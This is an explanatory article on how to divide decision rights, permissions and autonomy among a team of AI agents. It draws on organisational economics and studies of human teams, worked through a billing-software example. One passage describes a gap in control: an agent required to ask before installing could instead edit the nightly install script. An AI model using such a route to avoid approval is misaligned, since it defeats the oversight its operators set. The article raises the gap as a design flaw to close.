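# Delegating decision rights to teams of AI agents: when wider authority helps performance and when it harms it

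## What is a decision right, and how are decisions divided among AI agents that work together?

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a given question without asking anyone else. A head nurse may have the right to set the ward's rota, and a buyer may have the right to choose the supplier for orders below a certain sum. Companies have long divided such rights among people, and those that set several AI agents to work on one task must now divide them among the agents too. They must decide which agent chooses the plan, which may change files or spend money, and which may send back another agent's work.

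*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts to reach goals, wholly or partly on its own. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which the model works. The model reads the task history, chooses a tool call (such as a web search or a command to run a program), receives the result, adds the call and its result to the history, and chooses again.

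Kim and colleagues give three reasons to use several agents: a team can split a large task into parts, explore several routes at once, and have one agent check another. But a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one running memory, whereas team members must compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. Kim and colleagues call this the coordination tax. Their records of agents at work include examples of both the benefits and the tax. In a financial research task, a single agent searched for merger news first and company filings afterwards, and got only shallow results; a team could search in parallel. In a Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns, while a team assigned one member to check an inventory that every member could already see.

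A company might use a team of five AI agents to maintain its billing program. A planner reads fault reports and works out what to repair. Two coders change the source code. A tester runs the changed program and looks for errors. A release agent installs new versions on the machines that serve customers. A human engineer is accountable for what the team does.

### Capability, permission, decision right and autonomy

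The release agent has the capability to install a new version if it knows the commands. It also needs permission, which is what the software allows it to do. In this case, permission requires a password for the customer-facing machines. The engineer may give the agent that password but still expect it to ask before each installation, in which case the agent has permission but not the decision right. Autonomy is how long the agent runs without a person, which could be one command, an afternoon or a week.

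In practice, an agent's autonomy, decision rights and permissions often don't match. A coder that works for ten hours on a plan somebody else fixed has a lot of autonomy but hardly any decision rights. An agent can also hold an important decision right with hardly any autonomy, as when it runs for two seconds and approves a refund. The tester may have the right to stop a release but lack the permission to do it, if nobody gave it access to the release queue.

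Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil grade an agent on five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. The capability grade sets the highest autonomy level the agent can be given, and reviewers then decide how far below that it should work, based on risk, reversibility and accountability. Offices work in a similar way, since a fully competent employee may still need a signature. At the first level of autonomy, a person calls the agent for one bounded task, and at the second, the agent only advises. At the third, it carries out multi-step work under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard. At the fourth, people set goals and limits beforehand but don't approve individual steps, and at the fifth, they set only policies. The scale combines two things, because a higher level gives the agent both wider decision rights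 and longer periods of work without a person. There is a case for separating them, since a company can let its agents run all night and still require a person to approve every installation in the morning.

Permission and decision right are the easiest pair to confuse. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, argue that rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep people from doing everything they could do. They expect software to act up to the limit of its abilities unless designers build in controls. Their argument is not based on measurements, and it probably overstates the problem for language models, which often obey a written instruction to ask first. Still, an instruction is a weaker barrier than withholding a password the agent would need. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an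 analysis of how agent systems distribute authority, adds a less obvious gap, in which a request may need approval while another route to the same result stays open. For example, the release agent may have to ask before it installs anything but be free to edit the script that installs new versions every night.

Rights and permissions apply within a scope, the set of actions and targets that an agent's task covers. Scope normally narrows with each delegation. The engineer makes the planner responsible for the whole billing program, and the planner gives one coder only the tax calculation. Bucci and Lu call this narrowing attenuation. They recommend giving each delegate the minimum its purpose requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

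### The four steps of a decision

Most decisions have several parts, so asking who decides is often too coarse. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) split the process into four steps in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, which explains why large corporations survive even though their managers own little of them. Initiation is proposing how to use resources. Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead. Implementation is carrying out the chosen proposals. Monitoring is measuring how well the decision makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

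Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, since the same people typically do both, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesise that organisations separate management from control whenever the people who decide bear little of the financial result. The separation applies to each decision, so a person may manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has sole management and control of the same one. A coder that repairs the tax calculation and is the only one to approve the repair breaks this rule. Two coders that approve each other's repairs follow it, because each manages its own repair and controls the other's.

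An AI team can give each step of a decision to a different agent. The planner proposes a repair, the engineer ratifies it, a coder implements it and the tester monitors the result. Monitoring here loses part of its original meaning because agents have no salary to adjust, but a bad result can still change what an agent may do next. Researchers already build systems that divide decisions in similar ways. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), agents that each see only part of the facts agree on a menu or a division of tasks. One agent proposes, and its partner accepts or declines with a message. When they divide tasks, a leader agent also chooses when to stop and submit the final decision. *AuthorityLens* treats three parties as separate holders of authority: the user who approves a coding agent's requests, the assistant that executes them and a language model that reviews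 them.

Adding an agent to a step can loosen or tighten control. Suppose the tester gains the right to approve changes alongside the planner. If one approval is enough, either agent can let a bad change through, but if both are required, either agent can stop it. *AuthorityLens* points out that such arrangements look alike at the level of the whole system.

Bucci and Lu instead hold that a component exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something, while analysis and recommendation merely influence the decision. This rule is useful for deciding where to put access controls, but it understates the power of whoever makes the proposals. Bucci and Lu acknowledge that components that filter and rank options shape outcomes without formally deciding anything. For example, a planner that shows the engineer only one of five possible repairs has made most of the decision before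 the engineer is asked to ratify it.

### Hackman's ladder of team authority

In *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness* (1983), the psychologist J. Richard Hackman divides whole areas of decision between a team and its managers. A manager-led team only carries out the work, like a crew of flight attendants whose duties planners have set in advance and whose supervisor watches them in flight. A self-managing team also has authority over how it works. The members of a faculty search committee, for example, check their own progress and change their methods when they see fit. A self-designing team can also restructure its task, set its own norms and decide who joins or leaves. Hackman mentions mature industrial teams that have earned the right to hire.

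A footnote describes a rarer kind of group, found mostly in cooperatives and worker-owned firms, whose members also choose the group's purpose. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don’t Work*, calls such teams self-governing and gives the professional string quartet and the family grocery as examples. *Two Types of Authority Leaders Must Give to Self-Organizing Teams*, a guide from the training company Mountain Goat Software, places the self-organizing teams of agile development (a method of building software in short cycles) at the self-managing level.

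The billing team would be manager-led if the engineer dictated each repair and how to make it. It becomes self-managing when the engineer lists the faults and the agents choose the methods and divide the work. If the planner may also start a third coder or shut down a slow one, the team is self-designing, which is easier for software than for people because a new agent takes seconds to create. A self-governing team could abandon the billing program and build something else. Few owners would want that, and Hackman likewise advised managers of human teams to be firm about the ends and leave the means to the team.

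Hackman's ladder describes how a team and its managers divide authority, but not how the team's members divide it among themselves. In a self-managing team of AI agents, the planner may hold every right that the engineer has given up, or all five agents may share them.

### One fault in four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues distinguish teams by who may send messages to whom. Suppose customers with a discount are paying too much tax, and the fix requires changing two files, one that calculates the tax and one that prints it on the invoice.

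In an independent team, both coders receive the whole fault report, and each writes a complete repair without seeing the other's. An aggregator then combines the outputs. Kim and colleagues deliberately had the aggregator join the outputs without comparing them, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. A real software team would need more than this, because two repairs of the same file are likely to conflict, and whoever chooses between them controls the ratification step.

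In a centralized team, the planner acts as orchestrator. It divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It gives the calculation to one coder and the invoice to the other, passes both results to the tester, reads the tester's report, and accepts the repair or starts another round. The coders never talk to each other, so if one renames a data field that the other's file relies on, the planner or the tester has to catch it.

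A decentralized team has no such hub. The agents all propose repairs and criticise one another's proposals over several rounds until they agree. The coders can settle the field name between themselves, but no agent can make the final decision, so the team needs a rule for when they can't agree. A hybrid team keeps the planner in charge of assigning and accepting work but lets the coders message each other, so they can settle the field name directly and report back.

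The forms differ in how often they call the language model. If each agent takes up to *k* steps, a single agent makes about *k* calls and an independent team of *n* agents makes about *nk*. A decentralized team repeats the work over *d* rounds of debate, making about *dnk* calls. A centralized team makes about *rnk* calls over *r* rounds, plus *r* by its orchestrator. A hybrid team adds some rounds of discussion between peers. With three agents, ten steps and three rounds, the independent team makes about 30 calls and the other teams make at least 90, compared with 10 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues offset this in their experiments by matching the total number of steps, so each team member got fewer.

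A diagram of which agents message each other doesn't show which of them may make decisions. Kim and colleagues specify separately whether the orchestrator can override its workers, how it combines their outputs, and when it ends the work. Two centralized teams can therefore have the same diagram even if one orchestrator only collects its workers' results and the other rewrites them.

### A narrow, a middle and a wide grant

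The engineer still has to write down who may do what. The table gives three example lists for the billing team. Merging a change means adding it to the shared version of the program from which releases are made. Deploying it means installing it where customers use it.

| Action | Narrow grant | Middle grant | Wide grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a repair | Planner proposes; engineer chooses | Any agent proposes; planner chooses among faults that the engineer has listed | Any agent proposes; planner chooses and may add work of its own |
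| Edit files | Coders, in files that the engineer names, on a separate copy | Coders, anywhere in the billing program, on a separate copy | Coders and tester, anywhere in the company's code |
| Merge | Engineer | Planner, after the tester passes the change | Either coder, including its own changes |
| Deploy | Engineer; release agent prepares the package | Release agent, to 1% of customers; engineer approves the rest | Release agent, to all customers at any hour |
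| Spend | No agent | Planner, on computing time up to a daily limit | Planner and release agent, on any service within a monthly budget |

Most of the actions that the middle grant adds are reversible. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, unlike an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. Deployment is only partly reversible. The company can reinstall the old version in minutes but cannot unsend a wrong invoice, so the middle grant lets the release agent deploy to only one customer in a hundred.

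The wide grant changes how control is divided, as well as how much the agent can do. A coder that merges its own work initiates, implements and ratifies the same change, so other agents can only notice a mistake afterwards. This is close to the combination that Fama and Jensen's rule excludes. However, an engineer could set each row separately, for example by allowing wide editing but only narrow deployment.

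### What "performance" can mean

Whether the wide grant is better depends on what the company measures. Task success is the share of faults that the team repairs. Resource use covers computing, money and people's time. Consistency is whether the team gets the same result when it repeats a task. Harm avoided is harder to count because it consists of events that did not happen, such as sending a wrong invoice or deleting a record.

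Three of the measures that Kim and colleagues use are ratios that compare a team with a single agent. Coordination overhead is the number of extra turns the team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. Efficiency is the team's success rate divided by its number of turns relative to the single agent's. The task-level error factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Suppose a single agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at ten turns each, and a team solves 60 at thirty turns each. The team's overhead is (30 − 10)/10, or 200%. Its error factor is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, which means it fails less often than the single agent. Its efficiency is 0.60/3, or 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the single agent. In the actual experiments, the teams' success ranged from 81% above the single agent's to 70% below it, depending on the task and the form of team.

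A wider grant can improve some measures and worsen others, because the check that slows the work also stops mistakes. When the coders merge their own repairs without waiting for the planner, the team closes more faults in a day and the engineer spends less time on them, but some faulty repairs that the planner would have stopped reach customers. This loss may not appear on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), since there is no customer to receive the wrong invoice. *AuthorityLens* notes that existing evaluations of agents measure task success or resistance to attack, and not how a set-up distributes authority. A company that relies on them may learn that its agents repair more faults under the wide grant, but not which of the new rights produced the gain or which one let the bad repairs through.

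## What does economic theory say about when to delegate a decision?

People who hold a decision right often know less about the matter than the people who do the work. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) write that an organisation can remedy this by moving the knowledge to whoever holds the right or by moving the right to whoever has the knowledge. Suppose a coding agent in the billing team has spent hours working on the tax calculation. It can write up what it has learned so that the planner can choose the repair, or the planner can let the coding agent choose.

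Economists call the party that first holds a decision right the principal, and the party that might receive it the agent. In their models, both are people with somewhat different goals, such as a chief executive and a division manager. The engineer and the planner also fit these roles, as do the planner and a coder.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Jensen and Meckling call knowledge general if it is easy to pass on, as prices and quantities are. They call it specific if it is hard to pass on, like the quirks of one machine or the fact that a certain freighter is sailing half empty. The difficulty includes the recipient's effort to understand, since buying a physics textbook does not teach the buyer physics. It also includes delay, which can destroy the opportunity that made the knowledge valuable.

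It is also easy to underestimate how much information must be passed on, because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. One sentence could often have prevented a bad decision, but to be sure of including it, the sender would have had to pass on much more information, most of which the recipient would never use. For example, the coder may know that one group of old invoices follows a different rounding rule. Reporting this takes one line, but the coder has to realise that the planner's choice depends on it. Kim and colleagues' coordination tax is a burden of the same kind.

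Moving the decision avoids these costs but creates agency costs, because the new decision maker has its own objectives. Agency costs include the expense of designing rewards and controls, and the loss that remains because the controls are imperfect. Jensen and Meckling picture a decision right moving down a hierarchy from the chief executive. With each step down, the cost of inconsistent objectives rises, while the cost of poor information falls until the right reaches the level where the relevant knowledge is. The best level is where one more step down would raise the cost of inconsistent objectives as much as it lowers the cost of poor information. Even there, both problems lead to some bad decisions.

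Economic theory supports delegating some decisions and centralising others. A machine operator knows the machine best, but the chief financial officer probably knows most about how much the company should borrow. Better communication can shift decisions in either direction, depending on whose knowledge becomes easier to pass on. Jensen and Meckling mention Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used computers to collect detailed sales information and to direct its shops almost hour by hour. The department store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who could then do much of the buying themselves.

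In a market, decision rights tend to move to the people with the knowledge, because those people will pay the most for them. The buyer then gains or loses money depending on how well they use the right. Employees can't normally sell their decision rights, so a firm has to assign the rights and find another way to get people to use them well. The engineer has to do both for the billing team. Jensen and Meckling draw their cost curves without measuring them, so the engineer still needs a rough estimate of each cost.

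### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) puts the comparison into a formula and distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors they can hardly control, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. An engineer who approves the planner's repairs without reading them keeps formal authority but gives the planner real authority.

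In the model, a principal and an agent look for a project to carry out. The projects look alike at first, and some would do serious harm, so neither wants to choose blindly. They investigate separately. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth *a* to the principal on average, so *a* measures how well their interests agree.

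If the principal keeps formal authority, it picks its favourite whenever it is informed. When it is not, it approves the agent's proposal, if there is one, because a project worth *a* on average is better than none. The principal's expected gain is therefore

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*.

If the principal delegates, an informed agent picks its own favourite and nobody can overrule it. When the agent is ignorant and the principal is informed, the agent accepts the principal's suggestion. The expected gain is then

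*ea* + (1 − *e*)*E*.

Suppose that *a* = 0.8 and *E* = 0.6.

| Who has formal authority | Agent's chance of being informed | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.728 |
| Agent, who investigates no harder than before | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
| Agent, who investigates harder | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 |

If the agent's effort stays the same, delegation lowers the principal's expected payoff by 0.048. This equals *Ee*(1 − *a*), the chance that both parties are informed times the value the principal loses when the agent chooses the project. If only one party is informed, that party's project goes ahead whoever has formal authority, so delegation by itself does not improve the use of existing knowledge. The gain in the last row comes entirely from the agent's added initiative, and in this example delegation benefits the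 principal only if *e* rises above 0.64.

Aghion and Tirole explain why delegation should increase the agent's effort. While the principal can overrule it, the agent gains from its own investigation only when the principal is uninformed, which is 40% of the time here. After delegation, an informed agent always gets its favourite project. If the agent values the principal's favourite at 0.8 of its own, its return from becoming informed rises by 30%, from 0.40 to 0.52 of its favourite's value. But delegation is worthwhile in this example only if the agent's effort, *e*, rises by 60%, to 0.64. Effort must therefore respond strongly to the reward, or the reward must rise further because the principal investigates less.

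In the model, the principal investigates less once it has delegated, which the table doesn't account for. With *e* at 0.8, *E* can fall from 0.6 to 0.44 before delegation loses its advantage over keeping authority. The table also leaves out the effort the principal saves. A principal that is already very well informed has little reason to delegate. Once *E* is at least as large as *a*, the principal would rather have a delegated agent know nothing and follow the principal's suggestion, so it may as well keep the decision right. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect companies to keep control of the activities they know best from experience.

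Checking an agent can improve or weaken its work, depending on what the check is for. When everyone knows beforehand which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent is looking for a good project that nobody has identified yet, and more investigation by the principal makes the agent's search less worthwhile. For the billing team, a test that catches deleted customer records is the first kind of check. An engineer redesigning half of the planner's repairs is the second kind, at least if being overruled affects the planner's effort as it would a person's.

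A principal who keeps authority may also learn less from the agent. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who starts with information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. An agent whose interests differ widely from the principal's withholds this information, because a better informed principal would overrule the agent more often. If their interests are close enough, the agent shares it, and being subordinate may even encourage the agent to do so.

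A principal can loosen its control without changing who has formal authority, for example by supervising more people. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with many subordinates investigates each one less, and each shows more initiative. The principal does best to take on somewhat more subordinates than it could justify if their behaviour stayed the same, because being overloaded makes its promise not to interfere credible. A promise to spend the time on leisure instead would not be believable. Urgency also loosens control, because waiting for a full investigation delays the project's benefits. An engineer who takes on twenty AI teams may therefore give their planners a great deal of real authority without meaning to, even if every repair still needs a signature.

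Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle option, contingent delegation, in which the agent may start without approval and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. Suppose reversing a repair costs $500. The engineer will reverse it if a better repair would save $2,000, but not if it would save $100. The agent keeps more initiative than if it had to ask first, and the principal loses less control than under full delegation. This works only if reversal is possible, so it would not suit sending invoices.

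### Asking for a report or handing over the decision

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent has to work to become informed. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers an agent that already knows more than the principal. The principal can ask for a report and then decide, or let the agent decide. If the principal asks, a biased agent has a reason to distort its report. Dessein finds that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

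His starting point is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty and the recipient cannot verify it. Suppose the day's changes to the billing program need between zero and ten hours of testing, with every amount equally likely, and measure that amount on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for ten hours. Only the tester knows the right amount. The tester always wants *b* more than the engineer does, perhaps because its instructions stress finding errors. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

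If the engineer delegates, the tester always chooses *b* more than the engineer wants, so the engineer's loss is *b*². With *b* = 0.1, which is one hour, the loss is 0.010.

If the engineer asks for a report instead, the tester can't credibly give an exact figure. An engineer who believed the figure would get one that was an hour too high, and an engineer who subtracted the hour would give the tester a reason to add another. The tester can still credibly name a range. Lecture slides from Columbia University state Crawford and Sobel's general result, that each such game has a largest number of ranges, *N*, that the sender can distinguish in equilibrium. In this example, *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1, and the engineer's expected loss is

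1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

With a bias of one hour, *N* is 2. The tester reports either "less than three hours" or "more than three hours", and the engineer chooses the middle of the reported range, 1.5 or 6.5 hours. The boundary is three hours because a tester that finds a need of exactly three would like four, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. For any smaller need the tester prefers the lower decision, and for any larger need the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. The loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031, which is about three times the loss from delegating, because the engineer knows only a wide range while the tester knows the exact number.

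With a bias of three hours (*b* = 0.3), *N* falls to 1. The tester would ask for more testing whatever it found, so the engineer ignores the report and always allows five hours. This fixed rule has an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 0.090 for delegating, so the engineer should keep the decision despite learning nothing from the tester.

| Tester's bias *b* | Delegate freely | Ask, then decide | Delegate with a ceiling of 1 − *b* |
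|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

Full delegation beats asking in this example until *b* reaches about 0.29. The tester's report can be informative only when *b* is below 0.25, so whenever the report is useful, the engineer would do better to let the tester decide. The relative advantage of delegating is greatest when the bias is small. At *b* = 0.01, the engineer's expected loss from asking is more than thirty times the expected loss from delegating.

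In the last column, the engineer lets the tester choose any amount up to a ceiling, which is seven hours when *b* = 0.3. The ceiling prevents the largest excesses and otherwise leaves the choice to the tester. The loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which at this bias is well below the loss from either free delegation or the fixed rule. Some delegation is therefore still worthwhile at this bias, even though handing over the whole decision is not. A spending limit on the planner works the same way.

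Dessein also finds that giving the decision to an intermediary is optimal in some cases. Keeping a veto, he finds, usually makes the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The veto result depends on the agent knowing the right answer and anticipating the principal's response.

Dessein's main result depends on assumptions too. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) lists cases in which asking the agent for information can work better than delegating the decision to it. The principal may have private information of its own, or the agent may know only part of what matters. The size or direction of the agent's bias may depend on facts that only the agent can see. Some people dislike lying, which makes their reports more informative than the theory predicts.

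Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested the choice between deciding and delegating in a laboratory game. A manager has to pick one of three projects, A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four situations has occurred. In three of the situations, both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The manager can either decide after hearing a message from the worker, or let the worker choose and exclude some of the projects if they wish. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance that both want the same one is above 70%. Between about 52% and 70%, the manager should exclude C, and below that allow only A, which leaves the worker nothing to decide.

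Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when interests were less aligned, as the theory predicts. But their choice between delegating and asking did not vary significantly and steadily with alignment, and they often kept authority and relied on messages. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few managers who take messages at face value can make honesty worthwhile even for calculating workers. The experiment supports limits on delegated choices more clearly than it supports Dessein's preference for delegating over asking. It also tests only one simple game, in which interests conflict in only one situation.

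All of these calculations assume that a delegated agent knows the right answer. The following extension to agents that make mistakes does not come from Dessein or from Crawford and Sobel. Suppose that the tester misjudges the need for testing by a random amount that averages zero, has variance *s*², and is unrelated to the true need. If the tester decides, the engineer's expected loss is *b*² + *s*². Since always allowing five hours costs 1/12, delegating beats this fixed rule only if

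*b*² + *s*² < 1/12.

If the tester's bias is one hour, the engineer should prefer the rule once the tester's typical error (*s*) exceeds about 2.7 hours. With a bias of two hours, the limit is about 2.1 hours. The engineer should not delegate to a tester with a typical error of three hours, even if it has no bias. Meeting the condition does not make delegation the best option, because an engineer who believes the tester is unbiased could ask for its estimate, adjust it towards five hours to allow for error, and do better than by delegating or following the rule. Bias makes a report harder to learn from, whereas honest error mainly means that the engineer should give the report less weight.

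### When two decisions have to fit together

Many decisions in a team affect one another, as when two coders change files that share a data field. One party could make both decisions, or separate parties could make them and share information. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, gave his division managers wide authority and set up committees where they could exchange information. His General Technical Committee of 1923 brought together engineers from across the company without reducing the managers' authority over their own divisions. The historian Alfred Chandler, by contrast, held that coordination requires a managerial hierarchy.

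Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a company with two divisions to find out when each view holds. Each division's decision has to suit local conditions that only its manager knows, but the company also gains if the two decisions are similar. A multinational, for example, saves money by selling similar products everywhere but loses sales where local tastes differ. The managers care too much about their own divisions' profits. Either they talk to each other and then decide separately, or both report to a headquarters that makes both decisions in the interest of the whole company.

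Division managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters' aims are closer to their own than another division's are. But they tell headquarters less as coordination becomes more important. Suppose the northern division needs a heater of strength 8 and the southern one needs a heater of strength 2. If headquarters cares mainly about having one design, it will choose a strength near 5 for both, so each manager has a reason to exaggerate to pull the compromise closer. When the managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them listen to each other more, since a mismatch would hurt both. Their messages to each other become more informative, and headquarters' advantage in gathering information shrinks and eventually disappears.

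As a result, Alonso and colleagues find that decentralization can be better even when coordination matters a great deal. If the divisions are alike and decide at the same time, decentralization always does better once the managers' interests are aligned enough. Central authority is best when managers are biased enough towards their own divisions and the need for coordination is also large enough. They also find a case for letting one division decide for both, but only if it has more private information than the other, managers are only slightly biased, and coordination matters enough.

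In the billing team, the two coders may be able to agree on the name of the shared field without the planner if both want the whole repair to work. The case for letting the planner decide is stronger if the engineer scores each coder only on its own file. The model of Alonso and colleagues is about motives, though, and places no limit on how much the managers can say or understand. Two coders with the same aim can still fail to coordinate if one leaves out a detail or misreads a message, and the model does not predict how often that will happen.

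### What the models leave out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent that has learned nothing knows this and admits it. Suppose instead that such an agent proposes a harmful project half of the time, and that the harm is as large as the gain from the best project. In the earlier example, the value of delegating to the agent that investigates harder then falls from 0.76 to 0.60. The value of keeping authority falls less, from 0.728 to 0.608, because an informed principal can overrule the bad proposal, while an uninformed one approves it. Keeping authority is now slightly better than delegating, although the agent is informed as often as before. An agent's ability to recognize its own ignorance may therefore matter as much as how often it is informed.

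Whether to delegate also depends on the shape of the losses. In the testing example, an hour too many is as bad for the engineer as an hour too few. For a real billing program, too little testing could lead to thousands of wrong invoices, while too much only uses some extra computing time. An agent biased towards caution may then be a better choice than an unbiased one, and an equal bias towards too little testing could rule out delegation. The example's squared losses also stay moderate throughout, so its averages include no rare disaster that would outweigh many good decisions.

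The argument that delegating increases an agent's initiative assumes that the agent dislikes the effort of investigating and enjoys getting its way. Whether an AI agent works harder when it holds the decision is an empirical question, and even for people, field studies are needed to measure how strong the effect is. Aghion and Tirole also argue for delegating because people value control over matters that affect them and will accept lower pay or give up authority elsewhere to get it. That reason does not apply to an AI agent that earns no wage and cannot refuse the job.

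These models also assume that a principal delegates whenever it would benefit from doing so. Dessein and Holden (2021) drop this assumption by studying hierarchies whose members enjoy making decisions. Uninformed superiors then keep decisions they should delegate, and the problem is worst at the top of the hierarchy. A designer can respond by removing layers of management. On the billing team, the engineer's reluctance to give up control could lead them to keep a decision the planner should make, even if the planner is well informed and wants the same result.

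## When has more autonomy helped or hurt human teams?

The economic models assume that people respond in particular ways when they gain the right to decide, and researchers have measured some of those responses in human teams. *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat* (Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2022) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 69 studies of about 6,035 teams. It uses 415 effect sizes, which measure how strongly two things are related, such as a team's autonomy and its performance. On average, teams with more autonomy functioned better, and through better functioning they also performed better and had more favourable attitudes.

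In this section, autonomy means how much a team, rather than its managers, makes the decisions about its work. This is closer to the breadth of the team's decision rights than to what autonomy means for AI agents, which is how long they run without a person.

### Two routes from autonomy to performance

Ryu and colleagues examined whether autonomy affects performance through task-focused functioning, which is how well members do the work together (for example, how they plan and coordinate it), and relationship-focused functioning, which is how well they get on. Autonomy improved both, and both improved performance.

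An effect that passes through an intermediate step is the product of its links. Suppose that one unit of autonomy raises task-focused functioning by 0.3 units, and that one unit of functioning raises performance by 0.5. The task route then adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to performance. If the links in the relationship route are 0.2 and 0.4, that route adds 0.08, for a total of 0.23. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

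Ryu and colleagues found that routine work weakens the link from autonomy to task-focused functioning. If that link fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the task route would add only 0.05. The relationship route, which routine work did not weaken, would still add 0.08, for a total of 0.13. This fits Jensen and Meckling's argument about knowledge. When everyone already knows the best method, the team knows little that its manager doesn't, so letting the team choose the method does little to improve the work. Its members may still get along better because they have a say.

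Ryu and colleagues also tested task interdependence, the degree to which one member's work depends on what the others do. It made no difference to the effect of team autonomy, though several of the studies below seem to contradict this.

A positive average also doesn't show that autonomy caused the better performance. Many studies compare teams that already differ in autonomy, and managers may give more of it to teams that already perform well. Hackman's mature industrial teams, for instance, had earned the right to hire. Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding Reactions to Job Redesign*, described the effects of moving employees into semi-autonomous teams as mixed. Their own study followed such a change over time, but it measured how people perceived their performance, which is weaker evidence than a count of finished work or errors.

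### Gains when work is unpredictable or approval is slow

Interest in self-managing teams goes back to British coal mining in the early 1950s. Smith School of Business' *The Trouble with Self-Managing Teams* recounts that each miner had previously done only one of the jobs involved in extracting coal. With their managers' support, miners in South Yorkshire formed teams that did all the jobs, and the mine could then operate around the clock. The organisational theorist Eric Trist visited the mine and popularised the idea. The case is a poor test of autonomy alone because the miners took on more jobs at the same time as they gained control over their work.

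Cordery and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance*, came closer to isolating the effect by following wastewater treatment teams as they gained autonomy. Performance improved more where the work was more uncertain. A crew that faces unusual problems has more use for the right to choose its own response. Because the study followed the same teams throughout, a lasting difference between two teams, such as better equipment, cannot explain why one of them improved. The result agrees with the meta-analysis's finding about routine work.

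*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) provides stronger evidence that authority affects results, because it reports a field experiment. The researchers worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for public offices. Monitors normally had to approve the officers' purchases, and the experiment shifted some of this authority to the officers. Officers with more autonomy paid 9% less, and the quality of what they bought did not fall.

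Autonomy had a larger effect where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bandiera and colleagues also tested bonuses for good performance, which had little effect unless the officer's monitor approved purchases promptly. An officer whose purchases are held up by a slow monitor can do little to earn a bonus and loses more by having to ask for approval.

Aghion and Tirole's model compares a principal with an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. The Punjab experiment also involved a third party, the monitor, who held a decision right on the government's behalf but did not always use it in the government's interest. Under Fama and Jensen's rule, someone other than the proposer should ratify a decision. The experiment shows that separate ratification can do more harm than good when the ratifier is slow or has other aims, but it does not refute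 the rule. The experiment studied individual officers, not teams, so it does not show how team members share authority among themselves.

### Autonomy can cut a team off from outside knowledge

In *The Double-Edged Swords of Autonomy and External Knowledge* (2010), Haas studied 96 project teams at an international development agency with more than 10,000 employees. Some teams designed large investment programs for governments in developing countries, and others wrote research and analysis for them. The average team had 8.5 members, most of whom also worked on other projects. Haas notes that earlier research had found autonomy useful for stable, full-time teams but not necessarily for temporary ones like these.

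The agency measured performance unusually carefully. Its evaluation unit assembled a panel for each project, including at least two experts with no earlier connection to it. The panel read the documents, interviewed the team leader and gave two ratings on a three-point scale. The rating for strategic effectiveness measured how far the project furthered the agency's goals, and the one for operational effectiveness measured how appropriately the team had used its time, budget and other resources.

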